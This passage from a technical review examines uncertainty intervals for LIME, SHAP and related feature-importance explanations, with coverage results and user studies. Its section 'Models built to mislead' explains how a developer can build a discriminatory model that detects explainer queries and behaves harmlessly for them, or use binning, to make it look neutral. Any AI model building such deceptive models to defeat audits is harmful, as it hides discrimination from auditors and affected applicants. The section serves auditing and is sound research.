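Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the training data, and $\epsilon_n$ is a limit, derived from learning theory, on the gap between training loss and expected loss. This limit holds for all the models at once with 95% probability. The 2 appears because the training loss of $f^*$ may be too high by $\epsilon_n$ while that of the best-fitting model is too low by the same amount. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest importance in this set.

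Such an interval has to be wide when features are correlated. In the three-feature simulation, raising the first coefficient by 1 and lowering the second by 1 increases the expected squared error by only 0.02, compared with a noise variance of 1. Even a small tolerance therefore allows models with very different importances. Marx and colleagues search for the extremes by training models on a weighted mix of the importance and the training loss. If the search misses an extreme, the interval is too short and the guarantee no longer applies.

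The Bayesian interval needs a prior over models. The researcher draws models from the posterior, explains each one and sorts the importances they give a feature. If the true model is also a draw from the posterior, its importance for that feature is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. With 39 draws there are 40 places, and 38 of them lie between the smallest and largest importance, so that range contains the true model's importance with 95% probability.

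Exact posterior draws are rarely feasible for neural networks, and the conformal interval does without them. It works by rehearsing the analysis on simulated data:

1. Draw a model from the prior and calculate its importances.
2. Use this model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on the simulated outcomes in the usual way, explain it, and record how far its importances are from those in step 1.
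4. Repeat this 100 times and take the 96th smallest distance as the half-width around the importance from the real data.

The rehearsal includes the training method, so the recorded distances reflect that method's bias as well as its variance. With a simple distance like this one, the real outcomes affect only the centre of the interval, not its half-width.

The table shows the results for 100 true models with 100 training records each. The importance was the average absolute Shapley value over the dataset.

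| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee at 95% | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refitting | – | none | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | the set includes the true model; exact search | holds for every true model, over repeated datasets | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | correct prior; exact posterior draws | holds given the observed data | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | correct prior | holds on average over the prior and the data | 96% | 1.05 |

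The frequentist interval is about four times as wide as the other two because it has to work for the least favourable model. The Bayesian and conformal results use a prior that exactly matches the simulation, which no user can count on.

Marx and colleagues therefore also drew true coefficients centred on 1 while the methods still assumed a centre of 0. Bayesian coverage fell to 75%, while conformal coverage rose to 99%. The set-up doesn't easily explain the fall in Bayesian coverage. Adding 1 to every coefficient leaves the difference between the first two coefficients unchanged, and the data determine everything else well. Correcting the prior would move the posterior means by only about 0.01, so coverage should have stayed near 95%. A prior that is wrong about the difference does much more harm. If the first two coefficients were centred on 1 and −1, their 95% intervals would contain the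 true values only about 83% of the time.

Choosing a prior is harder for neural networks. Marx and colleagues calculated conformal intervals for digit classifiers trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST images. The intervals narrowed quickly and were negligible with 10,000 images. One prior was a normal distribution over the network's weights, but a network with random weights doesn't recognise digits, so the guarantee averages over models that are nothing like the true one. The other prior, centred on a partly trained network, is more plausible.

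The conformal method also shows when the data can't support a ranking of the features. For a car fuel economy dataset, it gave engine displacement, horsepower and weight high importance with narrow intervals. For a protein dataset, the intervals didn't make clear which features mattered more.

### A posterior for a deployed network

An organisation with a classifier already in use may not want to retrain it at all. A Laplace approximation builds a posterior around the existing weights. It treats the weights as normally distributed, centred on their trained values, with covariance

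$$\Sigma=(C+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

$C$ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights change, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. The less a weight affects the loss, the further it can vary from its trained value.

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies this to a network that identifies faults in the voltage of a power grid. Chen and colleagues draw 100 sets of weights and calculate an occlusion map for each by blanking out one short stretch of the signal at a time and recording how much the predicted probability falls. The 5th and 95th percentiles at each moment form a band. According to Chen and colleagues, Bykov and colleagues had earlier taken percentiles of heatmaps in a similar way, but for image networks with Bayesian training.

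The band runs from the 5th to the 95th smallest of 100 draws from an approximate posterior, and it contains the next draw from that posterior with probability exactly 90/101, or about 89%. This holds even if the posterior is too wide or in the wrong place, so it doesn't guarantee that the band contains the true importance. Chen and colleagues also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, so the band covers the pattern of importance over time but not its size.

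This posterior seems much wider than the variation that retraining would cause. Chen and colleagues measured how much the sampled networks' predictions disagreed, on a scale where zero means full agreement. The draws for the whole network scored 0.517, while five networks trained from different random seeds scored only 0.004. The five shared one training set, so new data would add some variation, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. It is partly because Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ with a rule that favors uncertain predictions on random noise.

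A second rule, which uses only the training data, gives a $\lambda$ of 37 instead of 118 for the whole network. With the smaller value, the least constrained weights vary almost 1.8 times as much. The width of the band therefore depends heavily on a setting that readers cannot check from the explanation.

The percentiles can still be informative. A stretch of signal that is important even at the 5th percentile is important in nearly all the sampled networks. Using the 5th percentile instead of the ordinary map raised the share of importance inside the actual fault from 44% to 63% for voltage swells, but lowered it from 36% to 32% for voltage sags.

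### Fixed models with missing information

Some intervals keep the model fixed but account for a source of uncertainty other than the random choice of perturbations. Ahn and colleagues consider a user who can't query the model and has only a stored list of inputs and outputs. Their procedure finds the stored inputs closest to the one being explained and fits a polynomial to them. It then repeats the fit on about 1,000 random subsets and takes percentiles of the results. The procedure estimates the model's slope at that input or, for a categorical feature, the change in output from switching the category.

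The usual regression interval assumes that the polynomial is correct apart from random noise. In one example with 2,000 stored points, these intervals contained the true importance for only one of four features, while the subset intervals did so for all four. In the coverage test described earlier, only the subset intervals' coverage kept improving beyond about 80%.

Ahn and colleagues deliberately give no expected coverage because the polynomial is only an approximation. They suggest choosing the settings by the width the user wants. Their caution is justified, since the subset size alone can change the width severalfold. Their subsets contained 90% of the nearby records for a credit dataset and two-thirds for COMPAS. The formula for subsamples implies that the part of the width that reflects sampling is about a third of what it should be for the credit dataset and 71% for COMPAS.

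Their email example has a more basic problem. A full second-degree polynomial in 57 features has 1,711 coefficients, but each fit used only 135 emails. Infinitely many polynomials fit those emails equally well, so the importances depend on which one the software returns.

*LUCID* also holds the model fixed. Its importance is the average squared change in the prediction when a plausible value, given the other features, replaces the actual one:

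$$\mathbb E\big[(f(Z',x)-f(z,x))^2\big].$$

Here $z$ is the feature's actual value, $x$ holds the other features and $Z'$ is the replacement. The user can query $f$ freely, so the uncertainty is about which replacements are plausible.

In the lender's first model, owning a home adds 0.4. For an applicant with both a home and savings, the importance of the home is $0.05\times0.4^2=0.008$ if 5% of people with savings have no home. But if that 5% comes from five people out of 100, an exact 95% interval for the share runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the importance could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.018.

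For numerical features, the method estimates the distribution of replacement values with a Bayesian model made of regression trees. Each of 2,000 posterior draws gives one value of the importance, and the percentiles of these values form the interval. On five simulated datasets where the true importance could be calculated, coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 92.9% to 99.4%. Coverage of the 50% intervals ranged from 52% to 69%, so many of them were wider than necessary.

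Of the 20 combinations of dataset and level, only the 92.9% result fell below its stated level. In that dataset, the spread of plausible replacements varied from record to record, and most of the misses involved extreme values with few similar records. These are good results, but the thousands of intervals in each dataset rely on the same handful of fitted tree models, so they provide less evidence than as many independent intervals would.

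*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the outcome of a new case. It measures the importance of whole blocks of data, such as a scan or a set of blood tests, by how much each block reduces the prediction error. Suppose disease is coded as 1 and health as 0, and a scan moves the prediction for a patient from 0.5 to 0.8. If the patient has the disease, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, a gain of 0.21. If the patient is healthy, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.64, a loss of 0.39. Even if the model is perfectly known, the scan's importance remains uncertain until the patient is diagnosed.

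Chandy and colleagues use half the data to train one predictor for every combination of blocks. On the other half, they calculate each block's Shapley value for every case and estimate how the high and low percentiles of that value depend on the inputs. For a new patient, the estimated percentiles are the ends of the interval. The number of predictors doubles with each added block, from eight for three blocks to 1,024 for ten.

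Chandy and colleagues prove a guarantee that, unlike the one for information-theoretic Shapley values, also applies to groups of inputs, apart from a correction for the penalty used to estimate the percentiles. They train the predictors only once, so the interval does not include the variation from retraining.

### Intervals for causal effects

Marx and colleagues warn that even the true model's importances are not generally causal. A thermometer reading predicts how many people go swimming, but heating the thermometer would not make more people swim. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate a causal effect, defined as the change in the average outcome if someone moved a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

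Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known causal effects. The network estimates the effects in a new dataset from the data table alone, with no black box to explain. To get intervals, they rerun the network on 100 bootstrap samples of the table. They tested the intervals on new simulated datasets.

| Simulated data | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Linear, effects identifiable | 81.9% |
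| Hidden common cause | 71.6% |
| Mixture of the kinds of simulation used in training | 65.1% |
| Random neural networks | 56.0% |
| Linear, effects not identifiable | 38.8% |

Effects are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them. The non-identifiable case shows most clearly why the bootstrap fails. Suppose a feature and an outcome are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6. If the feature causes the outcome, the effect is 1.2. If the outcome causes the feature, the effect is 0, but the data look the same. A network trained equally often on both situations will estimate about 0.6. With more data, the bootstrap interval shrinks around 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. Among features that were causes, coverage in the non-identifiable case was only 25%.

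The estimates can also be too small when the causal structure is simple. In 50 test datasets with one direct cause, the true effect averaged 1.33 and the estimate 0.66. Every bootstrap sample goes through the same network, so resampling the table doesn't reveal this kind of error.

The table's overall coverage figures for the neural networks and the mixture are doubtful. Flaxman and colleagues also report coverage separately for causes and non-causes, and in each case both separate figures are higher than the overall one, which is impossible if they all describe the same intervals. Even if the separate figures are the correct ones, they are between 67% and 73%, still far below 95%.

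Although the intervals are too narrow, the wider ones tend to have larger errors. The bootstrap standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.89 with the actual error. Discarding the features with the widest spread also reduced the average error considerably, so a user could treat a wide spread as a warning sign without relying on the stated 95% coverage.

Flaxman and colleagues also ran the method on data from a real marketing experiment, where the outcome was whether a customer visited a website. They first added a column that was a noisy copy of this outcome. Changing that column would not affect anyone's behaviour, so its true effect is zero. The method estimated an effect of 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.32. SHAP also ranked the column first, but correctly, since a noisy copy of the outcome is an excellent predictor of it.

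## Do the intervals make explanations more stable or more useful?

Adding an interval to a feature importance doesn't change the importance, so it cannot make an explanation more stable. In a test by Slack and colleagues, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP gave more stable explanations than LIME and KernelSHAP, but the Bayesian versions also chose their perturbations differently. There is less evidence that intervals help people. In an online experiment with 131 participants, *Show or Suppress?* (2021) found that showing a range next to each importance made decisions slower but no more accurate.

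### The stability test

Slack and colleagues measured stability by comparing the explanation of each input $x_i$ with the explanations of nearby inputs $x_j$:

$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in N_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\lVert\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j\rVert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}.$$

Here $N_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. The quantity is called the local Lipschitz measure, and a low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The test used 40 inputs and covered COMPAS, German Credit, MNIST images of the digit 4 and ImageNet images of French bulldogs. Stability improved by 53% on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on German Credit.

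The stability formula uses the importances but not their intervals. If BayesLIME and LIME use the same perturbations, kernel and penalty, they produce identical importances and stability scores. The improvement must therefore come from a difference other than the intervals.

Only the Bayesian methods used focused sampling, which picks perturbations where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Each batch was half the total budget, so at least half of the perturbations came from focused sampling. Choosing perturbations better reduces sampling noise, and the Lipschitz measure is very sensitive to noise. It divides the difference between two explanations by the distance between their inputs. If sampling alone makes the explanations differ by 0.02, the ratio is 0.2 for inputs 0.1 apart and 2 for inputs 0.01 apart, even if the black box behaves identically around both inputs.

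Focused sampling may not explain the whole improvement. If only sampling noise mattered, LIME would need 2.3 to 4.5 times as many random perturbations to become 53% more stable, depending on how Slack and colleagues calculated the percentage. In their ImageNet test, random sampling needed only about 1.5 times as many queries as focused sampling to get equally close to the reference explanation.

The software may account for some of the rest. Slack and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with default settings. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that KernelSHAP by default includes a feature-selection step that can set importances to exactly zero. If BayesSHAP skipped this step, it avoided a source of abrupt changes. BayesSHAP's prior also pulls the importances towards each other, which lowers the Lipschitz measure without making the explanation more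 accurate. Running both versions with random perturbations and matching settings would separate these causes.

An interval can still improve stability indirectly if the software uses it to decide when to stop sampling, as S-LIME does with its significance test. BayLIME instead improved stability by using the same informative prior in every run.

Greater stability also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. As Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. *Reproducibility Study of ‘SLICE’* (Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of LIME that removes unstable image patches and blurs the image instead of greying patches out. This version was more consistent than LIME on three image datasets, but LIME's explanations often overlapped better with the objects in the pictures. Overlap is an imperfect test too, because a classifier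 may rely on the background.

### A user study with masked digits

Slack and colleagues also hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important, then asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to recognise the digits. If an explanation finds the informative parts, hiding them should make the digit harder to recognise.

For each of 15 images, they ran LIME and BayesLIME with seven numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to about 3,200. They kept the LIME explanation with the highest fidelity (how closely the surrogate matches the black box) and chose the BayesLIME explanation using the error score described earlier, the probability density of a zero error. People misidentified 30.7% of the digits masked with BayesLIME and 25.7% of those masked with LIME (one-tailed $p=0.028$).

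The difference is less than one digit in 15, and the evidence for it is modest. A two-tailed test, which also allows for LIME being better, would give $p=0.056$. The reported standard errors also don't fit this result. A five-point difference with $p=0.028$ implies a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points for each rate, but the paper gives 0.3.

Since the two methods give the same importances on the same perturbations, the study mainly compared two rules for choosing among explanations. Choosing by BayesLIME's error score may be the better rule. But if it did better only because it tended to pick explanations with more perturbations, a user could get the same benefit by always running more perturbations.

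The participants saw masked digits without intervals, so the study did not test whether people read intervals correctly. It also measured which parts of a digit matter to human readers, and these may not be the parts the network uses. Slack and colleagues leave the effect of uncertainty on users' trust to future work.

### What people do with a displayed range

*Show or Suppress?* comes closest to testing this. Participants acted as wine inspectors and used a model's quality score, from 0 to 100, to accept or reject wines. The display listed the importance of five chemical properties, such as alcohol and acidity, as points added to or subtracted from an average score. Some participants also saw a range, such as ±1.0, beside each importance. In a pilot, the ranges appeared as violin plots, which many people could not read.

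Each participant judged 15 wines using a display with ranges and 15 using one without. They took 18.3 seconds per wine with ranges and 15.3 seconds without, a statistically significant difference. They got 12.0 of the 15 right with ranges and 12.6 without, but this difference was not significant. The ranges also had no detectable effect on trust, confidence or how helpful people found the display.

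Another version reduced the importance of properties with uncertain measurements instead of only showing the uncertainty. People using it got about 13.9 wines right and trusted the system more.

The model's score indicated the correct accept-or-reject decision for every wine, so any display that persuaded people to follow the model would have improved their results. The experiment could not show whether ranges help people notice when a model or an explanation is wrong, which is the main reason to display them.

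The ranges also described measurement error in the inputs. If they had described sampling uncertainty, the developer could have run more perturbations until the ranges were too small to matter, and users would not have needed to interpret them.

Interviews with 12 people revealed several ways to misread a range:

- One participant believed that a wine's low level of vinegar taint should raise its score, but the display gave it an importance of −0.1 ± 1.0. She took the range as a reason to add a full point to her own estimate.
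- Another became less certain of the total score after seeing the ranges, although they only broke down an uncertainty that the display had already shown.
- A third expected the ranges to add up to the range for the total. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total range is smaller than the sum.

Shapley values make the last mistake even easier to make because their errors are not independent. In the two-feature model, each importance has its own interval, but the two importances always add up to exactly 0.8.

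Even people who know machine learning well can confuse the uncertainty of an explanation with the uncertainty of the prediction. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool for displaying feature interactions on such people, and one of them initially made this mistake. People may also overlook the information. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants in an online study often spent little time on the explanations. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), most participants without a background in AI were uncomfortable with the numerical measures.

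Even people who understand an uncertainty display may not know what to do with it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one scheduler looking at uncertain forecasts of staff absences asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another's answer was to plan extra staff for the uncertain days. An interval around a feature's importance rarely suggests such a direct response.

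In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores for a model that classifies blood cells. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, which the study calls overreliance. But half of those 30 responses concerned wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no reason for doubt, so the agreement may be due as much to the scores as to the experts.

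None of these studies showed people a sampling interval for a LIME or SHAP importance and measured whether it helped them catch more errors. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, reviewed 92 papers and concluded that explanations that account for uncertainty are still at an early stage. Most of the research examined uncertainty in the data, model, explanation method or human user separately.

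### What a narrow interval leaves open

The value LIME estimates depends on the kernel width. Two analysts who choose different widths and run enough perturbations can therefore report narrow intervals that do not overlap, even if neither has made a calculation error.

The way the explainer removes features can matter even more. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants who own a home and 0 to everyone else. Half the applicants own a home, and exactly the same people have savings. For an applicant with both, we can compute the Shapley values in two ways:

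| How the explainer replaces a removed feature | Home | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| With values from random applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| With values that fit the features kept | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the second definition, knowing that the applicant has savings reveals that they own a home, so savings share the credit. Both rows are exact, so a sampling interval around any of the four numbers would have zero width. Sarpong and Commey argue that a Shapley value is not fully specified unless it is reported with the method used to remove features.

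The recommended way to check whether two methods really disagree starts with confirming that both explain the same output and group features the same way. The next step is to compare their reference inputs and how they remove features. Comparing sampling errors makes sense only after these checks, and intervals help with that comparison.

Users also can't tell from an interval whether the explanation applies to similar inputs. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box around an input in which the surrogate stays close to the black box. In their main tests, "close" meant within 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method queries points in a box, enlarges the box if they all pass, and shrinks it if one fails.

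This gives a probabilistic guarantee, because the sample could miss a region where the surrogate fails. If the failures fill 1% of the box, 1,000 uniformly random queries have about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. If they fill only 0.1%, the chance is 37%. On real datasets, the boxes for LIME were typically much larger than those for SHAP, so LIME's explanations applied to a wider range of inputs.

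### Binned ages and the noise from rerunning

Data engineers often group a numerical feature into bins before passing it to a model. Patel tested how much this affects explanations, using a random forest that predicts whether a person in a census dataset earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. In one version with three bins, all ages from 44 to 90 became 67.

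Patel compared the resulting change in age's importance with a noise floor, the typical change from rerunning the explainer on the original data with a different random seed. For each of 120 people, KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions and LIME used 5,000 perturbations. The table shows the median change divided by the noise floor, so a value above 1 means binning changed the importance more than a rerun did.

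| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME | Predicted classes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Two KernelSHAP runs typically differed by 0.00036 in the importance of age. If the errors are normal, this noise floor corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.0007. Using three equal-width bins changed the importance by 0.0215, roughly 29 times the interval's half-width. A narrow sampling interval would therefore not show how much the importance depends on the binning.

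LIME's interval would be about ±0.005, and the same binning changed the LIME importance by 0.0073. These numbers can't be compared directly with KernelSHAP's because, in Patel's set-up, a LIME importance is the change in output per standard deviation of age, while a SHAP value is a contribution to the predicted probability.

Binning may still affect LIME's explanations despite the low ratios. Patel used the same random seed before and after binning, which cancelled much of the sampling noise, whereas the noise floor comes from comparing different seeds. At a ratio of 0.06, someone comparing two separate LIME runs could not distinguish the effect of binning from noise.

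KernelSHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault either. Patel proves that binning inside the model gives the same KernelSHAP explanation as first binning the ages of the explained person and the reference people. Binning changes the age the forest receives, so the forest's behaviour may change. Shapley values must also add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so they change whenever that difference does, while LIME's intercept can absorb some of the change.

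The three most important features typically stayed the same in every version, but the estimate of how much age contributed changed. A reader who only wanted a short list of features would not have noticed. The usual quality checks would not have revealed the change either, because the forest's accuracy on new data and LIME's median fit barely moved. The study covers one feature of one dataset, so the ratios may not carry over to other models.

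Patel turned off LIME's default binning so that the test would not compare binned ages with ages LIME had already binned. Anyone comparing LIME explanations from two systems should check whether this binning was on or off in each.

### Models built to mislead

Slack and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to an attack that Slack and other researchers had developed against LIME and SHAP. The attack works because many perturbations don't resemble real data. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly when a record looks artificial.

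For example, a lender's model could reject women who apply for a loan but switch to a simple income rule whenever it detects an unrealistic combination of features. Nearly all of LIME's queries would then return the income rule's output. BayesLIME would assign high importance to income and near-zero importance to sex.

The intervals could make this explanation look especially trustworthy. A linear surrogate can fit a simple income rule very well, so the intervals would be narrow and the error score high. More perturbations would narrow the intervals further, but the values would still be misleading.

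Sarpong and Commey explain that restricting the queries to realistic records makes the switch harder to hide. But a second model has to generate those records, and an auditor would have to check that model too. A developer can also mislead through binning. Patel reports that Hwang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a developer could use choices like this to make a discriminatory model appear neutral in SHAP explanations.

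### What to report with an interval

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature importances. Seven of the items affect how a reader should interpret an interval:

| What to report | Why it matters for an interval |
|---|---|
| How the study defines and groups features, and any rescaling before display | An interval for a word doesn't apply to a sentence, and rescaling changes its width |
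| The reference inputs and how many there are | A different reference sample can move the whole interval |
| How the explainer removes features or generates perturbations | This determines the target value |
| How the explainer samples coalitions, and how many | This determines the sampling error |
| Random seeds, variance estimates and checks for convergence, where feasible | Readers can repeat the run and judge its precision |
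| At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A narrow interval can surround a poor description of the black box |
| Known weaknesses that apply, such as correlated features | The interval doesn't include errors from these sources |

The checklist covers feature importances in general, so it omits several details specific to intervals. Readers also need the stated level, such as 95%, and whether the interval is for one feature or for all of them together. For Bayesian methods, the report should include the prior and whether the software applied the kernel as weights or as sampling probabilities, since this choice can change BayesSHAP's importances substantially. For LIME, it should also include the kernel width.
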